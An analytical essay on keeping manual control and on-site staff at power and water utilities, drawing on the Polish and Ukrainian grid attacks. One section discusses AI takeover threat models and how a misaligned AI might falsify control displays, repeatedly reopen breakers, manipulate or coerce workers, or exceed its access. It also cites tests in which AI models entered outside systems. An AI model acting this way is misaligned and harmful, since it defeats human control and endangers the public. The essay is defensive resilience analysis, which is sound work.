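Another attack that morning shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents and also generates electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attack began at about 7:00 a.m. and that staff started recovering the equipment at about 7:30. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

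The operators were probably on site, because they began quickly and worked directly on the controllers. CERT Polska attributes the short outage to their prompt response. They succeeded even though the attackers remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the repairs started. If the attackers had stopped the turbine again, the operators would probably have been there to notice.

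Maintenance was under way at the heating plant, so the staff wrongly assumed that the contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and the company reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks that day. The staff's error did little harm to the recovery, because reloading a known good program was a reasonable response to either a mistake or an attack. At the Marshall pipeline spill, by contrast, a wrong explanation had led controllers to restart a burst line.

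Resetting the controllers erased their logs and made the investigation harder. Analysts needed more than three months to work out what had happened. When a city is cold, staff will usually put restoring heat first, and they should. A plant could preserve more of the evidence by keeping copies of its logs elsewhere.

The heating plant's quick recovery does not prove that the farms needed operators. Repairs to a stopped turbine at a heating plant are urgent in winter, while repairs at a wind farm that is still generating can wait. The plant also had enough equipment in one place to justify a permanent staff, whereas keeping one person at each of 30 farms at all hours would take about 150 employees. The better lesson for the farms is to keep tested backups of their settings, because a technician who arrives with them can do in an hour what might otherwise take days.

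At a much larger plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, security software automatically detected and blocked the destructive part of the attack, so operators had nothing to undo.

### Ukraine in 2015

The best-known case of power being restored by hand took place in Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at substations belonging to three regional distribution companies. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to a US government alert of February 2016. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, told its customers it had lost 30 substations for about three hours. Outages across the affected areas lasted one to six hours.

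Protection relays did not prevent the blackout, because a breaker that opens on command is not an electrical fault. Control room operators had lost the use of their controls and could not restore power remotely, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Local manual control can also keep an attacker from opening them again.

The crews restored power much faster than the companies restored remote control. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in March 2016 that the control centers were still not fully working more than two months after the attack. Devices at 16 substations no longer responded to remote commands, so workers still had to operate the breakers there by hand. During that time, the companies lost the labor savings that remote control normally provides.

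Zetter also reported experts' warnings that many American control systems had no manual backup, which could make recovery harder in the United States. This is too pessimistic for ordinary substations, where most utilities can still operate breakers by hand at the switchgear, as the lineman did in the Idaho National Laboratory test. However, they may not have enough people to do it in many places on the same evening.

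### Whether smaller crews could do the same

Recovery time depends mainly on how many substations each crew has to visit. If a utility loses 30 substations and each visit takes an hour, including the drive, ten crews can visit them all in three hours. Five crews need six hours, which is how long the longest outage in Ukraine lasted, and two crews need 15. POWERGRID's abandoned maintenance hubs in India, with three or four substations each, would have kept the number of substations per crew low.

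*Operations Manager*, an undated National Grid job advertisement, describes a wider team of 28 people covering eight operational sites in Warwickshire. If half of them were available at night and worked in pairs, they could go to seven sites at once, and the first pair to finish could go on to the eighth. On these rough assumptions, the team could repeat what the Ukrainian crews did.

London could be harder to cover. National Grid's *Operational Planning Engineer*, a similar advertisement, describes a team that covers about 33 substations but does not say how many people are in it. If the team had seven pairs, each would cover nearly five substations, so the last site could wait about five hours even if every visit took only one hour. A team with as many people per substation as Warwickshire's would have about 115 people and could reach every site much sooner. These are high-voltage transmission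 sites, and a distribution company such as SSEN has many more small substations to reach.

Weeks of manual operation would be a greater strain. Keeping one person at each of the eight Warwickshire sites would take 1,344 hours a week, so all 28 people would have to work 48 hours each, with nobody on leave or doing repairs. The company could avoid this by sending crews only when a breaker needed switching, since most breakers stay in the same position for long periods. Operations that had taken seconds would then take perhaps an hour, and a storm during those weeks could leave customers waiting much longer.

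The North Hyde incident suggests that such estimates may be optimistic. National Grid got one engineer to one site in under half an hour, but making the site safe took until morning and involved work at a second substation. A breaker that attackers have only opened is much simpler to deal with than a burning transformer, but a crew still has to check that nobody is working on the line and that closing the breaker will not feed a fault. The crew may have to do this while control room staff cannot see the rest of the network.

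Drills provide little evidence to settle the matter. North American utilities rehearse attacks every two years in an exercise called GridEx, but it mainly tests communication and decisions, not how quickly crews can drive to dozens of substations. Heathrow's engineers managed their switching without a full rehearsal, but they were already on site and had a written plan. A utility could get a better answer without having to open any breakers. It could tell its crews one night, without warning, that a region had lost remote control, and record how long they took to reach each substation.

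## Whether removing on-site staff removes a check on AI systems

Crews in Ukraine could restore power by hand because the attackers controlled the computers but not the switchgear. People might have a similar advantage over a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system would run in data centers that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people still do much of that work. Applied to utilities, the argument goes like this:

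1. If a misaligned AI system needs people to run physical infrastructure, they can stop it by refusing.
2. On-site operators are among those people.
3. Remote operation removes them from the sites.
4. Remote operation therefore weakens a check on AI.

IFPTE, the union whose draft law would have banned remote operation at federal dams, feared that AI would eventually make the operators' decisions. The broader claim about refusal comes from researchers who study AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes.

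### Whether people could stop an AI by refusing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about governments. States have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, so even autocrats need some popular support. Soldiers and police can question or refuse orders. If AI replaced these people, governments would have less reason to serve human interests.

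*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leverage that people could have over AI. It may depend on what they supply, or they may be able to impose costs on it. Utility workers could have both, since a mechanic can refuse to repair a transformer and an operator can disconnect a data center.

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI keeps a fraction θ of its productivity if people get too little to go on working. People need a share *h* to be as well off as they were before AI, and a share *m* to sustain their labor and institutions. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, a division that benefits both sides exists only if

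θ < 1 − (the larger of *h* and *m*)

Suppose AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands. People then need a third of the resources to be as well off as before. If sustaining their labor takes less than that, the AI has reason to give them a third only if it would lose more than a third of its productivity without them. If the AI didn't need people at all, they could keep their old standard of living only if the AI would lose more than a third of its possible output in a conflict.

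Mohseni assumes without proof that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. In this part of the model, humanity is a single party that can withhold all its work at once. In practice, an owner can replace an operator who refuses an order.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks that within ten years AI systems will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand themselves even if every human died. Lee, a technology writer, expects this to take about 50 years and puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. He argues that robots may do 99% of many jobs but that someone has to be on site for the rest, so a mine in Chile would still need a person there.

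Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the number is 20 million, the 29,800 operators of non-nuclear power plants in the United States are about 0.15% of it, and removing them all would hardly change the total. But headcount is a crude measure of leverage, because an operator who can disconnect a data center tonight has more immediate leverage than a miner whose output will reach a chip factory in several months.

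AI systems could also need people without having to obey them. In an essay from January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and that they might manipulate or coerce those people. In the debate with Lee, she said that once AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Dependence on people is therefore a strong check only while AI needs more of them than it could deceive, pay or threaten.

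Mohseni also cites Barnett's 2024 objection that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. An AI system that operators can shut down has a motive to get rid of them first. This is a fair argument against relying on refusal alone, but an AI that needed nobody could still compete with people for land, energy and materials.

Few power plants supply only a data center, so operators who shut one down to stop an AI would also black out homes and hospitals. They would have to be very sure that something was wrong before doing so. Operators at a substation that supplies only a data center could cut power to the data center alone, but backup generators would keep the computers running until the fuel ran out.

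### What an on-site operator adds

On-site operators are an independent check only if they have some information that the software can't alter and a control that it can't override. If they see only the software's screen and can act only through its commands, a false reading will deceive them as easily as it would someone a hundred miles away. Operators at the Missouri River dams were normally in a similar position, though they could switch to local controls.

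On-site operators get some of that information without looking for it. They can hear a breaker open or smell burning insulation, even if the screen shows nothing unusual. A wrong chemical dose is much less obvious. State attendance rules can require a licensed operator to be at a water plant, but the operator will catch a false chlorine reading only by testing a sample by hand or checking the reading against a separate instrument.

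Manual controls also require people who know how to use them. Joseph Blount, Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, told senators in 2021 that many of the older workers who could run the pipeline manually had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. After the ransomware attack on the company, the company's executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting the computerized controls would be faster than running the pipeline manually.

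On-site operators are most likely to provide a check on AI systems at plants where they regularly use local controls and have the authority to stop equipment without asking first. They probably provide little check if they spend their shifts at a screen.

### What remote operation takes away

Remote operation moves a person away from the equipment but doesn't necessarily remove the person's decision. If every command has to come from a remote operator, that operator is still a human check on AI systems. Many substations also lost their resident operators decades before anyone worried about AI takeover, so any new loss of on-site operators is mostly at dams, water plants and gas plants.

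Replacing the remote operator with software would be a larger change. The network settings that Corna and Oliveira tested do not distinguish between a person and a program at the same level, so an owner could make the switch without altering anything at the substation. Remote operation also makes it easier, because there are fewer consoles to automate. CISA's voluntary guidance would not prevent it.

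Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that handing authority to an AI system does not by itself mean that people have permanently lost control, because they may still be able to replace the system or take the authority back. At an unstaffed site, doing either depends on whether the owner has kept the local switches and the workers who know how to use them.

### Repairs, fuel and work orders

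Even without operators, a power plant needs mechanics, fuel and spare parts, and a water plant needs chemicals. People still inspect and repair POWERGRID's remotely run substations. This continuing need for workers and supplies is the best objection to the claim that remote operation ends AI's dependence on people.

Refusing to do repair or supply work takes longer to have an effect. An operator at a switch can cut off a supply at once. A mechanic who refuses to service a transformer may have no effect for months, because the transformer will keep running until it fails. A driver who won't deliver chemicals stops a water plant only when its tanks are empty. Repair crews and suppliers could therefore gradually weaken an AI system that depended on the infrastructure over the long term, but they could not stop a harmful command immediately.

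Crews would also have to recognize that an order should be refused. A crew that receives an order on a tablet to replace a failed cooling pump at a data center may have no way to tell whether a manager, a scheduling program or an intruder wrote it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI could speed up physical production, predicts that people will work under AI direction before fully autonomous robot factories arrive. If that happens, instructions from an AI will be a normal part of the job and no reason for suspicion.

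An owner could require a known supervisor to confirm unusual orders. A telephone call is a weak safeguard if software can imitate the supervisor's voice, so the most dangerous jobs might need a face-to-face briefing or a code agreed in advance. Requiring confirmation would delay some legitimate repairs, and it would work only if the supervisor had independent evidence that the job was necessary, rather than reading the same order on another screen.

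### Fewer people to deceive, fewer rooms to guard

Merging control rooms reduces the number of people an AI system would have to deceive or replace. Suppose it sent plausible but harmful instructions to ten substations, and each operator on duty had an independent 20% chance of recognizing the danger. The chance that at least one operator would recognize it would be 89% with one operator at each substation, but 36% with two operators in a central control room.

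This calculation exaggerates the advantage of a larger group because it treats the operators' judgments as independent. Ten operators with identical screens could all accept the same wrong explanation, as Enbridge's staff did during the Marshall spill. The operators in a central room can also see all ten instructions, which may reveal a pattern that someone at a single substation would miss.

A single control room is also easier to protect. An owner could require a second person to approve dangerous commands, and keeping that person on duty at all hours would take a tenth as many employees in one control room as at ten separate stations. An owner that merges its control rooms and spends part of the savings on a second approver could end up with a better check on those commands than before.

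Anyone who takes over the control room can reach every site connected to it. Better protection makes a takeover less likely but doesn't reduce the damage one could cause. On-site switches that can block remote commands limit that damage, provided someone can get there to use them.

### One harmful command under four arrangements

Unauthorized access by AI has already happened: during tests in 2026, AI models entered real outside systems. Suppose a misaligned AI system gets into a utility's control network and sends a command to open a breaker that supplies a town. If the utility has put that system in charge of the remote console, it already has the access it needs. Protection relays would not prevent the blackout, just as they did not in Ukraine.

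In the first three rows of the table, the key at the breaker is in the remote position.

| Arrangement | Who could notice | Who could stop it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on site | The operator, who may hear the breaker or see its position | Nobody, unless the operator has had a warning and turned the key to local | The operator, within minutes |
| Human operator at a remote console | The remote operator if the screen is accurate, otherwise customers | Nobody, if the command doesn't pass through the operator's console | The remote operator within seconds if the controls work, otherwise a crew after travel |
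| AI at the remote console | A supervisor or a neighboring control room if someone is watching, otherwise customers | Nobody, though an interlock or safety limit might block it | Someone who takes over the console, or a crew after travel |
| Local manual control only | The worker who receives the order to open the breaker | That worker, by refusing | The worker if still there, otherwise a crew after travel |

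The on-site operator can more easily undo this command than stop it, because the breaker opens before anyone can cross the room. The operator can then turn the key to local, check that the line is safe to energize, and close the breaker by hand. After that, the AI system can't open it again over the network.

A remote operator may be able to close the breaker faster, but the AI system could immediately reopen it, and keep doing so until someone turned the key on site or disconnected the system from the network. If the system also falsified the display, the operator might not know the breaker was open until customers called. Remote operators have a better chance if the AI system has to trick them into sending the command, because they can refuse to send it.

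When AI runs the console, it can send commands without anyone's approval, and the substation's equipment accepts commands from that console. The utility needs someone on duty with the authority to switch the AI off and the skill to take over. Without that person, customers have to wait for a crew to arrive even if the remote controls still work.

Only local manual control requires a person to carry out the harmful action. Under this arrangement, an AI system can't open a breaker with a network command, so it would have to send a worker a convincing order to open it, perhaps for maintenance. The worker could still be fooled, but would have time to question an order to cut a town's power at two in the morning.

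Local manual control slows operation at all other times. Every routine switching job needs a visit, and so does every emergency that the relays don't handle, which can mean delays like the one at San Bruno. A utility could reasonably keep local manual control for a few breakers that rarely need switching and would do great harm if someone misused them, but it could not run a whole modern grid that way.

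On-site staff help more when there are more breakers to close, because operators at each substation could all start at the same time, while crews would have to drive from one substation to the next. However, some commands can cause harm that can't be undone. If the system closed a breaker and energized a line while a crew was working on it, reopening the breaker would not save an electrocuted worker. The linemen's lock and tag are better protection because they prevent the command from taking effect.

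### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The main American attempt to keep manual controls available is the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. Congress passed it to protect against hackers rather than AI, but a switch that works without a computer would help against both. Senators first introduced a version in 2016, after the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), its report on a later version, explained that the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

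Utility Dive described the bill as a plan to study how "low-tech redundancies" could replace automated systems. According to Security Today (2019), some experts thought a return to manual operation was a legitimate way to protect the grid, while others thought it could be expensive and inefficient. That objection applies more strongly to running equipment by hand every day than to keeping a manual switch for emergencies.

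The act became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defense bill. It ordered a two-year pilot program in the national laboratories, according to the text republished by CustomsMobile. Energy companies could volunteer to look for new kinds of weaknesses and help evaluate ways to isolate their most important control systems. The options included analog and nondigital controls, purpose-built systems and physical controls. Congress authorized $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. The act gave agencies no power to issue new regulations, so it did not require companies to install manual switches or keep staff who could operate them.

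The published results are mostly guidance for engineers. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* (2022) lists 20 new categories of weaknesses in control systems, a searchable collection of more than 75 security standards, and model security designs for substations, power plants, control centers and smaller energy sources. The group, which included people from 35 organizations, also wrote a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which means designing equipment to prevent or reduce serious damage from cyberattacks.

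A physical limit, such as the backup valve that limited the pressure at San Bruno, can protect an unstaffed site without depending on anyone to recognize a false reading. But it can only protect against dangers that the engineers anticipated, whereas a trained operator might respond to an unexpected one.

The department's summaries include no example of a site returning to manual control and no estimate of how many workers a company would need to operate by hand. As of December 2025, the web page for the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* still listed the final report as "coming soon". The department may have completed tests that it has not published, because the law exempts information that companies share under the program from public disclosure. The engineering work has continued with *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and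 Smith, 2025), a guide produced under the department's cyber-informed engineering program.

The act paid for research. At the median wage for power plant operators, the full $11.5 million could instead pay about 113 people for one year before benefits, enough to fill about 22 round-the-clock posts. Paying for studies was reasonable at that price, but a company can't learn from them whether its own workers could run its equipment by hand.

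### Paying for manual operation

In May 2026 CISA announced CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare critical infrastructure for cyberattacks during international conflicts. CISA advises companies to practice replacing damaged systems or switching to manual ones, the American Hospital Association (2026) reported. CISA also advises them to plan to operate in isolation for weeks to months, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

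In July, CISA, the FBI and international partners published more detailed advice with the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). They recommend physical connections that a company can cut to separate its most important control systems from all other networks. They warn that workers will probably have to take over some processes by hand when those connections are cut. In a crisis, many companies would also compete for the same fuel, chemicals, equipment suppliers and emergency specialists.

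Isolating the network could cut off an AI system that was getting in from outside, but it would not stop one that the owner had installed inside, so the owner would also need a way to switch that system off and work without it.

The agencies accept that complete physical isolation may be impractical for companies with many scattered sites, and suggest dedicated fiber or strong encryption for the links that have to stay. A utility with its own fiber could therefore disconnect from its business network and the internet and still run its substations from a control center, without staffing every site. It would need people at the substations if the fiber links failed or an attacker was already using them.

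Keeping one person at each of ten substations around the clock for two months would take 28 people, each working five 12-hour shifts a week. That schedule is within PHMSA's suggested weekly limit for pipeline controllers, but two months of it would be exhausting. Staffing the ten sites permanently, with normal hours, would take about 49 employees.

A reserve would be much cheaper than permanent staff. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Department of Homeland Security suggested that utilities plan to use retirees, supervisors and other qualified people if they ran short of control room staff, according to E&E News' *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst*. Training 28 reservists for four days each per year would take 112 working days, about half of one employee's working year. The utility would also have to pay instructors and maintain the manual equipment.

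Retirees would be most useful in the first few years, before their skills faded and the utility replaced the equipment they knew. Colonial's problem would return unless younger workers trained alongside them. The agencies advise companies to test isolating all their vital systems together, because testing only one may miss a hidden dependency. During the same exercise, a utility could have its reservists operate the actual switchgear on circuits where a mistake would not cut off customers.
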